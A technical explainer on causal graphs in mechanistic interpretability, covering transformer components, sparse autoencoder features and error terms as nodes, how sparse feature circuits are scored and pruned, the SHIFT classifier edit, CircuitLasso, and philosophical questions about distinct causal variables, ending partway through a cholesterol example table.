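# Causal graphs of neural networks that mix components, learned features and error terms

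## Components, features and error terms as nodes of a graph

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Anyone with full access to the network can record or overwrite any number it computes while it runs, but this access doesn't provide a readable explanation of why those numbers lead to one output and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide one, often as a causal graph. The nodes are quantities inside the network, the arrows run from causes to effects, and a path from input to output is a candidate explanation of some behaviour.

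Researchers do not agree on what the nodes should be. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the candidates, from whole layers to single directions in activation space. The network's own components tend to be hard to interpret, and finding units that are easier to interpret requires training an additional model. Some newer graphs mix types of node, so a single number with a label such as "plural noun" may be connected to an unlabelled vector with hundreds or thousands of entries.

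### The residual stream

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It turns each token of the text into a vector, the token's embedding, and runs the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on every position separately. Neither layer replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an output and adds it on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a recurrence for r(i), the vector at one position after block i:

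r(i) = r(i−1) + attention output(i) + MLP output(i), where r(0) is the embedding.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream, which does no processing of its own, and adds its output back to it. Layers therefore affect one another only through the stream.

Unrolling the recurrence gives r(i) as the embedding plus the output of every layer so far, so the contribution of any one layer, such as the MLP layer of block 3, is a definite vector. An attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs. The usual formula obscures this because it stacks the heads' results and multiplies the stack by one matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying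 each head's result by its block and adding the products gives the same output. Heads, attention layers and MLP layers are the network's components.

Two complications affect which arrows a graph should have. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it (layer normalisation), so a layer's input is not exactly a sum of earlier contributions. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis for simplicity. The order of the layers inside a block also varies. Usually the MLP layer's input includes what the attention layer of the same block has just added. In the Pythia models, a family of open language models, the two layers run in parallel, so a block's attention layer has no effect on that block's MLP layer, as Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

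### Why components are hard to read

Components are convenient nodes because there are few of them and they need no extra training, but one component serves many purposes. Mueller and colleagues describe a whole layer as encoding many features and playing many causal roles. Researchers can therefore find that a layer matters for some behaviour without learning what it contributes, and overwriting it disturbs much else. Attention heads are smaller, but each still outputs a vector and almost always has several functions. Heads are also awkward to test because other heads sometimes compensate when researchers knock one out.

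The next smaller unit is the neuron, a single coordinate of an activation vector. It too usually responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so no sensible label fits it. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. This works only if few concepts are active on any one input.

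A count by Elhage and colleagues suggests why a network might need to do this. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, each dimension of the stream has about a hundred neurons upstream and about a hundred downstream.

The case against using neurons as nodes is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Individual coordinates inside an MLP layer have a special status because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Coordinates of the residual stream do not, since one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the network's behaviour. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after a further matrix has mixed the internal activations. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, where the task was to match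 a verb to a singular or plural subject, switching to the internal activations reduced the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100. With a better method for scoring neurons, roughly 200 of them preserved nearly all of the behaviour when the researchers set all the other neurons to their average values. This makes neurons about as compact a description as the learned features described next.

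Some of the 200 neurons may not be readable, because a small set of neurons can be sufficient for a task while its members have other functions elsewhere. The older evidence on readability favours learned features. In the conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to rate features and neurons in Pythia-70M, and the raters found the features significantly easier to interpret. But "neuron" in that study means any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, so the ratings are not a clean test of the neurons that Arora and colleagues recommend.

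### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train separately, on activation vectors collected from one place in the language model. It rewrites each vector x in two steps. The encoder subtracts a constant vector, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a second constant vector and sets negative entries to zero. The outcome is a long list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by a learned direction vᵢ of length one, adds the results together, and adds a constant vector b (the bias). What comes out is the reconstruction. Since the reconstruction is never perfect, the full equation has one more term:

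x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

The last term, ε(x), is the error, which is the true activation minus the reconstruction. A dictionary feature consists of a direction vᵢ and a number fᵢ(x) that measures how strongly the feature is active on the input x.

The SAE's training objective penalises large errors. It also penalises feature activations, so that only a few are above zero for any input. This second penalty makes features readable, because a rarely active feature has a chance of standing for one thing, but it is also one reason the error does not vanish. SAE dictionaries have more features than the activation has entries. Marks and colleagues trained theirs for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many, and for Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model, they used ready-made SAEs with eight times as many. With more feature directions than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so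 some features must overlap.

The equation is exact because ε(x) is defined as whatever the SAE's reconstruction leaves out of x. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues report that the errors of their Pythia SAEs account for 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. They keep the errors as nodes so that the graph still includes parts of the behaviour that the dictionary misses. A feature activation is one number, usually with a tentative interpretation, whereas the error is an unlabelled vector with as many entries as x. In the conference version, they concede that error nodes are too high-dimensional and coarse for a fair comparison with neurons.

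A transcoder is a small network that uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features stand in for the layer's computation, whereas an SAE's features re-describe a single vector. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a variant whose features can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. Transcoders also make errors, and the graphs in that paper have four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output scores.

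### Structural causal models

To be causal, a diagram of a computation must show what would happen if someone intervened to change a value. The standard way to make this precise is the structural causal model. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) defines it as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. The rest are endogenous, and each has an equation that gives its value as a function of the other variables.

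A neural network fits the definition easily. The input text is exogenous, the activations are endogenous, and the equations are the network's arithmetic. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) applies one such definition to both symbolic programs and neural networks, and gives an entire layer as an example of a variable. A variable can therefore be any size, whether a single number or a vector with a thousand entries.

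The equations determine the graph's arrows. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines Y as a parent of X if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the value that X's equation returns. For example, let A range from 0 to 9, and let B be true when A is greater than 5. Changing A from 5 to 6 changes B, so there is an arrow from A to B. A's equation returns 0 whatever B is, so there is no arrow from B to A. If following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, the graph is acyclic, and each input determines exactly one value for every variable. These values can be computed in order, parents first, as in an ordinary pass through a transformer.

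An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves all other equations unchanged. The variable loses its incoming arrows because its former causes no longer affect it, while everything downstream responds to the new value. The order of two interventions matters only if they target the same variable, in which case the second overrides the first. Common choices for the constant are zero, the variable's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. *Causal Abstraction* and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) both rely heavily on the last option, in which the model runs on input x but one node is forced to the value it would have had under input x′.

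This leads directly to the quantity that most circuit studies report. Let m be some number computed from the network's output, and let a be a node. The indirect effect of a is the value of m after an intervention on a, minus the value of m without it:

IE = m(clean input, with a set to its value on the patch input) − m(clean input)

Marks and colleagues use the example of the clean input "The teacher" and the patch input "The teachers". Their m is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", so it is positive when the network gives "are" the higher probability. To score a neuron, one runs the network on "The teachers" and records the neuron's activation, then runs it on "The teacher" with the neuron's activation replaced by the recorded value. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that m is −3 on the clean input and rises to −1 when the neuron's activation is replaced. The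 indirect effect is 2, so replacing this one activation multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about seven. If m is +3 when the network runs on "The teachers", then changing the whole input has a total effect of 6, and the neuron's indirect effect is a third of that. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the same experiment would give −2 in their notation.

### Mixed-grain graphs

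A mixed-grain graph is a causal graph whose nodes are of different sizes or levels. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues are an example. They keep the features and error terms with the largest estimated effects, and treat scalar features and error vectors equally as nodes. A graph can also include a whole attention head or MLP layer alongside features taken from its output. Mixing levels allows an explanation to be detailed where the dictionary works well and coarse where it does not, without leaving anything out.

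Such a graph may not be one coherent causal model. A structural causal model allows interventions on all its variables at once, in any combination of values, but the definitions of some variables make certain combinations impossible. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a model that contains low-density, high-density and total cholesterol. Nobody can set these to 120, 70 and 180, because the total is by definition the sum of the other two, 190, rather than an effect of them. Networks have many quantities related in this way, including the residual stream. SAE features add a further difficulty because they are high-level variables built from overlapping sets of low-level ones, which *Causal Abstraction* notes earlier theory had no way to treat.

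The other question is how to divide credit. If a graph contains an MLP layer with an indirect effect of 3 and a feature of that layer's output with an indirect effect of 2, it is unclear whether the 2 is part of the 3 or adds to it. Even when all nodes are the same size, indirect effects measured one at a time may not add up to the total effect, for example because heads compensate for one another. Mueller and colleagues say that current shortcuts for searching over sets of components do not fully solve the problem of assigning credit to groups.

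### A two-feature example

An example small enough to check by hand makes both questions easier to handle. Let the activation be x = (2, 1), and let the dictionary have two features, with directions v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one. They are not perpendicular (v₁·v₂ = 0.6), in keeping with real dictionaries. The rule for feature activations is

fᵢ = max(0, vᵢ·x − 1)

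and the bias b is zero. Since v₁·x = 2 and v₂·x = 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 = 2, both features have activation 1. The reconstruction is v₁ + v₂ = (1.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.4, 0.2). For the output measure take m = x₁ + 2·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of x. This stands in for everything that the network does with the activation afterwards, and it gives m = 4.

| Part of x | Value | Vector it adds to x | Amount it adds to m |
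|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Error | (0.4, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Sum | | (2, 1) | 4 |

The error here points the same way as x and is a fifth as long, so it supplies 20 percent of m but has only 4 percent of the squared length of x. Published error sizes are usually in squared units too, so an error with 15 percent of the variance is typically a vector nearly two-fifths as long as the activation, when the activation is measured from its average.

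Setting feature 1 to zero, while holding feature 2 at 1 and the error at (0.4, 0.2), changes the activation to (1, 1) and lowers m from 4 to 3, an effect of −1. Setting only feature 2 to zero gives −2.2, and setting only the error to zero gives −0.8. The three effects add up to −4, which accounts for all of m, because m is a plain weighted sum and each intervention holds the other two parts at their original values.

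## How sparse feature circuits are built

To build a sparse feature circuit, Marks and colleagues start with a language model, SAEs for its activations, a set of example inputs, and a number m computed from the model's output. They rewrite the activations as features plus errors, estimate how much each feature and each error affects m, and discard those with small effects. The remaining nodes and edges form the circuit.

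### Splicing the dictionaries into the network

The SAEs cover the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. For Pythia-70M, which has six layers, Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs, one for each of these outputs in each layer and one for the token embeddings. Each training run used about 2 billion tokens of text. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they used ready-made SAEs with 16,384 features each, and none for the embeddings. The Gemma SAEs are placed at slightly different points from the Pythia ones. For example, the attention SAE is applied to the heads' results before the attention layer's final matrix mixes them.

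As the model runs, the researchers replace each covered activation x with the sum of its features, bias and error. This doesn't change any values in the network, but it does change the record that gradient software keeps of how each value was computed. The feature activations and the error now come between x and everything downstream. This enlarged record is the expanded graph, whose nodes are feature activations and error vectors, with a separate set for each token position.

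Most features are inactive on a given input. Pythia's residual-stream SAEs have tens of thousands of features, but only 54 to 108 are active on an average token, depending on the layer. A feature that is zero on both the clean input and the patch input has no indirect effect, because swapping its value changes nothing. Error vectors, however, are almost never zero, so every activation that has an SAE also contributes an error node that could have an indirect effect.

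### Scoring the nodes

Measuring an indirect effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node and every pair of inputs. Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients instead. The gradient of m with respect to a node a, written ∇ₐm, lists how fast m changes as each entry of a changes slightly and everything downstream responds. A single backward pass through the network gives this gradient for all nodes together. The cheaper of their two estimates, attribution patching, assumes that m keeps changing at this rate all the way from the clean value to the patch value:

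IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_patch − a_clean), with the gradient taken at a_clean

The calculation needs two forward passes, one on each input, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of nodes. The dot in the formula means ordinary multiplication for a feature and a dot product for an error vector, so an error vector with hundreds of entries also gets a single score.

In the two-feature example above, m = x₁ + 2·x₂, so the gradient of m with respect to x is (1, 2). By the chain rule, a feature's gradient is the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which gives 1 for feature 1 and 2.2 for feature 2. The error's gradient is (1, 2). The estimated effects of separately setting feature 1, feature 2 and the error to zero are −1, −2.2 and −0.8, the same as the exact effects.

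In a real network m is not a weighted sum of the activations, and the estimate can miss an effect entirely. Suppose that m = max(0, a − 1), that a is 0 on the clean input and that a is 3 on the patch input. The true effect is 2. But m is flat around a = 0, so its gradient there is zero and so is the estimate. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, which applies the method to a larger model, gives such zero gradients as the reason for using the second estimate, integrated gradients. This takes the gradient at several points between the two values and averages:

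IE ≈ (1/N) · [sum of ∇ₐm at the points α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch] · (a_patch − a_clean)

Here α takes the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N − 1)/N, and Marks and colleagues set N to 10. In the example, the ten points are 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3. The gradient is 1 at the seven points above 1 and 0 at the other three, so the estimate is 0.7 · 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

The better estimate, integrated gradients, takes more compute. Setting a node to an intermediate value also changes every node downstream of it, so two nodes on the same path need separate passes. The compute therefore grows with the number of intermediate values, N, and with the depth of the network. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and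 the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the team used them in the experiments below.

Some tasks have no natural patch input. For these, the researchers use zero as the patch value, so the score estimates the effect of switching the node off.

### Two changes to the backward pass

The formulas above take it for granted that the software returns sensible gradients for features. It doesn't do so by default. In outline, the code at each location in the network has to look like this:

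```
f      = encode(x)
x_hat  = decode(f)
error  = stop_gradient(x - x_hat)
x_new  = x_hat + error        # the same numbers as x

on the backward pass:  gradient(x) = gradient(x_new)
```

The rest of the network then uses x_new. The stop-gradient in the third line makes the error a constant on the backward pass. Without it, every feature's gradient would be exactly zero.

In the two-feature example, raising feature 1 from 1 to 1.1 moves the reconstruction from (1.6, 0.8) to (1.7, 0.8). If the software recomputes the error as x minus the reconstruction, the error shrinks from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.2), so the sum is still (2, 1) and m is still 4. The recomputed error cancels any change to a feature in this way. The stop-gradient prevents this by holding the error fixed at (0.4, 0.2) while the feature changes. The sum then becomes (2.1, 1) and m rises by 0.1, which gives the feature its correct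 gradient of 1.

Treating the error as a constant distorts the estimated effects of earlier layers. Those layers affect x, which determines both the features and the error, but with the error frozen, gradients can reach them only through the features. Suppose an earlier layer raises x₁ by 0.1. Since m = x₁ + 2·x₂, m rises by 0.1. The SAE's rule was fᵢ = max(0, vᵢ·x − 1), so feature 1 rises by 0.1 and feature 2 by 0.06, which together add 0.1 + 0.132 = 0.232 to m. The error changes by (−0.036, −0.048), which subtracts 0.132. A backward pass that ignores the error would give 0.232, more than twice the true effect.

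The last line of the code fixes this with a pass-through gradient, which copies the gradient of x_new back to x and skips the SAE. Earlier layers then receive the gradient they would have had in the original network. The method needs the stop-gradient to score features and the pass-through gradient to score anything upstream of them.

The same arithmetic shows that an error depends on the outputs of earlier layers, so error nodes have incoming edges as well as outgoing ones.

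### Keeping nodes and edges

Marks and colleagues average each node's score over the example inputs and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. The circuit therefore also keeps nodes that push the model towards the wrong answer. If all inputs follow one template, with the subject always at the same position, a feature at two positions counts as two nodes. For free text, the researchers first add up each feature's scores over all positions, so the feature counts as one node.

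Edges have thresholds too. The score of an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d estimates the effect on m, rather than on d, of the influence that u has directly on d. In the 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues treat two kinds of edge separately. Some edges join neighbouring parts of the network, from the residual stream to an attention or MLP layer that takes its input there, or from such a layer to the stream just after it. Their score multiplies the gradients along the way:

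score = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

Other edges join the residual stream after one layer to the residual stream after the next. Part of what u does to d then passes through the attention and MLP layers in between, and other edges already account for that part. The preprint subtracts it, with one term for each intermediate node k:

score = ∇_d m · (∇_u d − sum over k of ∇_k d · ∇_u k) · (u_patch − u_clean)

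The published version defines all edges the same way, by how d would change if u took its patch value while every node between them kept its clean value. It computes this change by placing stop-gradients on the nodes in between.

The old and new definitions agree for Pythia, the only model in the preprint, but they can differ for other models. Suppose u is a single number in the residual stream, the attention layer adds 0.5·u, and a parallel MLP layer adds 0.4·u. Then d = 1.9·u, and both definitions give 1 for the direct route, the old one by subtracting 0.5 and 0.4 from 1.9. Now suppose the MLP layer works on the stream after attention has added to it, as in most transformers. It adds 0.4 · 1.5·u = 0.6·u, so d = 2.1·u. The old formula subtracts 0.5 · 1.4 = 0.7 for attention and 0.6 for the MLP layer, which leaves 0.8. The new definition still gives 1, because it doesn't subtract the route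 through attention and then the MLP layer (0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2) twice, as the old one does.

Marks and colleagues compute an edge that ends at an error node with two backward passes, rather than a separate pass for each of the error's hundreds of entries. The first pass finds the gradient ∇_d m. They then treat the gradient's entries as fixed weights, take the weighted sum of the error's entries, and run the second pass from that sum.

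The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, so that people would have a manageable number of nodes to label. For Pythia's circuit for agreement across a relative clause, they used 0.1 for nodes and 0.01 for edges.

### The subject-verb agreement tests

In the main test of the method, a model must match a verb to its subject. Each pair of inputs differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In the simplest of the four sentence types, the verb immediately follows the subject ("The parents"). In another, the verb belongs to a relative clause. The two harder types place a phrase or clause between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the noun nearest the verb may be a distraction.

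The researchers built circuits from one part of the data and tested them on another. Their main measure is faithfulness. They set every node outside the circuit C to its average value at that position and record the average m, written m(C). They do the same with every node averaged, m(∅), and with the whole model M intact, m(M):

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 when everything is replaced by its average, and 4 for the circuit (invented numbers), faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

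| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and error nodes that give most of the performance | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes in the labelled relative-clause circuit | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first two rows, neuron circuits need 15 times as many nodes as feature circuits in Pythia and 100 times as many in Gemma. Some of that gap comes from how the study counts nodes. Its neurons include the mixed coordinates that Arora and colleagues advise against, and each error vector in a feature circuit counts as one node although it holds hundreds of numbers. The test also leaves out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit.

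Marks and colleagues therefore repeat the test with error nodes removed. The circuits do somewhat worse without the attention and MLP errors, but performance collapses when the residual-stream errors are removed, so badly that even large circuits can't match the full model.

Replacing one of Pythia's residual-stream activations with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. The residual-stream SAEs explain 85 to 96 percent of the variance, about as much as the others, so their errors probably raise the loss more because layers affect one another only through the residual stream. Small faithful circuits therefore depend on keeping the residual-stream error terms, which nobody can label.

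A second test, completeness, avoids most of this difficulty. It measures how well the model does without the circuit, by setting the circuit's nodes to their average values and leaving everything else intact. The ideal score is 0. Averaging only a few nodes from the feature circuits was enough to wipe out the model's performance, even with all the errors left in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. This is better evidence for features than the faithfulness comparison, because the error vectors don't contribute to the features' result. However, it supports only the weaker claim that a few features are necessary for a behaviour, not that they are enough to produce it.

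The readability ratings ran from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects in the relative-clause task averaged 62.3, and the corresponding neurons 30.2. Randomly chosen features scored 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. The study recruited its raters, machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, through a Slack channel, so other people might rate differently.

The labelled circuits describe a plausible mechanism. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the relative clause. At the end of the clause, attention moves information about the subject to the last position, where features that promote singular or plural verbs use it. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase whose main noun has a particular grammatical number. In each model, the circuit for relative clauses shares over 85 percent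 of its features with the circuit for prepositional phrases such as "near the cars", so the model apparently handles the two constructions in much the same way.

The researchers kept the circuits in the last two rows of the table small enough to label, and these circuits recover about a fifth of the model's performance. Recovering most of the performance requires a larger graph, most of which has no labels.

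### Editing a classifier

If the features in a circuit have correct labels, removing some of them should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Marks and colleagues tested this with a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). For each of two models, Pythia and Gemma, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right by detecting gender. The researchers then built a circuit for the classifier, read through its features, and set to zero the ones that seemed irrelevant to the profession, which were 55 of 67 features for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma.

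The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about profession, both overall and for the one of these four groups with the lowest percentage.

| | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| After removing features | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
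| After removal and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

Although it was retrained only on the original biased data, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Removing the features cut the rate at which the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender from 87.4 percent to 54.0 percent, which is close to chance. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

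For Gemma, removing features did considerable damage that only retraining repaired. A rival method that routes the prediction through a list of relevant concepts reached 90.2 percent on Gemma, against 76.0 for SHIFT before retraining. Still, SHIFT is a demanding test of the labels, because people chose the features by reading them, without seeing labelled examples that separate gender from profession. It tests the edges much less, since a list of high-scoring features would have been enough.

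The same researchers also ran the method on behaviours that nobody had picked in advance. They grouped passages of text by the internal state of Pythia-70M as it predicted the next word, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was "to" before a verb. Its circuit contained two mechanisms, one for words that "to" can follow directly ("were excited to") and one for cases with an object in between ("asked us to"). The researchers call evaluating these circuits an open problem, so the circuits are best treated as leads for further study.

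### What later methods changed

Later work still traces effects through a graph of small units, but changes how researchers obtain the scores, nodes or edges. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) removes the need for approximate gradients. It replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and follows only the part of attention that copies content between positions. For a given input, these pieces combine linearly, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the scores. Arora and colleagues keep gradient-based scoring but use MLP neurons as nodes. Because neurons are the network's own units, this method needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error. The design in *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* trains the connections between features to be exactly sparse, so two features are either connected or not, and researchers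 don't have to choose an edge threshold.

CircuitLasso departs further from the original method, because it learns edges without intervening on the model or running a backward pass. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record activations on many inputs and then use regression to predict later activations from earlier ones. If Z_i holds the feature activations at an earlier place and Z_j those at a later place, they look for the matrix of weights A that minimises

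‖Z_j − AᵀZ_i‖² + λ·‖A‖₁

The first term penalises bad predictions. The second penalises the total size of the weights, which forces most of them to zero. This type of regression is called the Lasso. Each nonzero weight is an edge. The order of computation in the network fixes the edge's direction, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the activations.

CircuitLasso's appeal is its speed. Yin and colleagues compared it with attribution patching for edges on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known. They counted a mistake for each edge that had to be added or deleted to get the true circuit. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 mistakes per task and took 16.3 seconds. Attribution patching averaged 2.98 mistakes and took 49.1 seconds with integrated gradients, and averaged 3.61 mistakes and took 33.7 seconds without them.

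"Comparable accuracy" describes those figures fairly, but every method's accuracy is low. The paper gives details for 16 of the tasks, whose true circuits have 3.3 edges on average, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.3 mistakes per task. CircuitLasso makes about 2.3 on these tasks, and 81 percent of its mistakes are missed edges. The benchmark also uses the network's own units as nodes, so it doesn't test edges between SAE features.

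The evidence for those edges is thinner. Yin and colleagues traced a circuit through GPT-2 small, an older language model, on sentences that people had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. When they removed nodes, the circuit scored about as well on faithfulness and completeness as one from Marks and colleagues' method, though the comparison left out SAE errors. They also tested individual edges by deleting them from the regression model that CircuitLasso had fitted, not from GPT-2 itself. That test can show which weights matter to the regression, but not whether GPT-2 uses the connections.

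One edge in the GPT-2 circuit shows how a regression weight could differ from a causal effect. It runs from a feature for hunger and thirst to a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call the link spurious and suspect that the two ideas just occur together in the data (one of the sentences is "He said that himself was hungry."). They average each feature over all the words of a sentence before the regression, which makes such coincidences more likely to show up in the weights. Changing the hunger feature and checking whether the other feature changes too could settle whether the link is causal. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

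CircuitLasso also did well on the biographies task. It took 36.5 seconds for Pythia, compared with 257.6 for SHIFT. After retraining, its classifier identified the profession correctly 94.2 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for SHIFT. On this task, however, CircuitLasso uses features from a single layer and no edges between them. Yin and colleagues point out that this amounts to training a sparse linear classifier on those features.

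A CircuitLasso graph has no nodes for error terms. Whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct stays in the part of the data that the regression doesn't explain. Suppose one feature affects another only through an error vector in a layer between them. The graph of Marks and colleagues shows this route as two edges with an unlabelled node in the middle. A regression that links only neighbouring layers may miss the route, and one that links the two features' layers directly may show it as a single edge from one readable feature to the other.

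## When a set of variables makes a coherent causal model

The graphs of Marks and colleagues have features and errors as nodes, but leave out the activations that these add up to. Adding the activations as extra nodes would be a problem, even though every value in the graph would still be correct, because each activation would be tied to its parts by definition, as total cholesterol is to the two kinds that make it up.

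### Distinct variables

Causes have to be distinct from their effects. The philosopher David Lewis took this to mean that the two events must not overlap and that neither may imply the other. Saying "hello" loudly can't cause saying "hello", because nobody can say it loudly without saying it.

Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, agrees that causes must be distinct from effects but argues that overlap and implication are poor tests of whether they are. Parts and wholes are things, such as an ion channel and the nerve cell membrane it is part of, whereas the causes and effects in a causal model are variables, such as the channel's conductance and the voltage across the membrane. It is hard to see what it would mean for the conductance to be part of the voltage.

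Woodward's replacement is independent fixability. A set of variables passes if interventions could set each variable to any value it can have on its own while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. A combination of values counts as possible even if no one has the equipment to produce it or the laws of cause and effect rule it out. Only logic, mathematics, the meanings of the terms or the structure of the space of states can exclude it. The position and momentum of a particle therefore pass, even though momentum is mass times the rate of change of position, because mechanics treats every pair of values as a possible state. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail, because it is logically impossible to do the second without the first.

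The membrane's voltage and its channels can also vary separately, as an experiment shows. The channels carry currents that change the voltage, and the voltage changes how well the channels conduct. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this loop with a voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage at a chosen level regardless of the currents. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp is on. So a causal model can include variables for both a whole and one of its parts, provided that they can vary separately.

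In the two-feature example, the feature activations and the error pass the test, since any two feature activations and any error vector combine to give some activation x. Adding x to the set makes it fail, because once both features are 1 and the error is (0.4, 0.2), x can only be (2, 1).

### What goes wrong when a definition ties variables together

Low-density cholesterol (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HDL) protects against it, but doctors often report only the total. A standard causal model could include all three and treat the total as an effect of the other two, with the equation total = LDL + HDL. This works as long as nobody intervenes. An intervention on the total removes that equation, so the model can make predictions about a patient with a total of 180, LDL at 120 and HDL at 70, which is impossible because LDL and HDL add up to 190.

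The usual test for direct causation also fails. To find out whether LDL causes heart disease, one varies LDL and holds the other variables fixed. But with HDL fixed at 70 and total cholesterol at 190, LDL has to be 120. Since LDL can't vary, the test wrongly shows that it has no effect. Baetu discusses this example in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, along with two remedies considered by Woodward, whose earlier paper it comes from. One is to reject any graph whose variables fail independent fixability. The other is to keep the graph but ignore combinations of values that violate a definition when working out what causes what.

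When x is (2, 1), feature 2 is 1 and the error is (0.4, 0.2), feature 1 has to be 1. If a graph contained all four variables and we tested each one by holding the other three fixed, we would find that neither feature affects anything. The same would happen with every feature in a network.

Baetu objects that the cholesterol equation isn't a definition, because an experiment could test whether all the cholesterol in the blood is either LDL or HDL. If "total" were just a name for the sum of the two, it could equally well name any other function of them, and we would learn nothing about the world from the equation.

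The claim about blood is fair, and the fuller cholesterol example below includes a third kind. The claim has less force for networks, because the error is defined so that it and the features add up to x, apart from rounding. But Baetu's point about names still applies to networks. The equation x = features + error would hold just as exactly for a dictionary of random directions, so it is no evidence that the features describe how the network works.

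### Ambiguous interventions

Suppose a doctor decides to lower a patient's total cholesterol. The treatment must lower LDL, HDL or both, and these have different consequences. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value chosen for one variable leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. They give two hypothetical sets of risks:

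| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease if the two kinds have opposite effects | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

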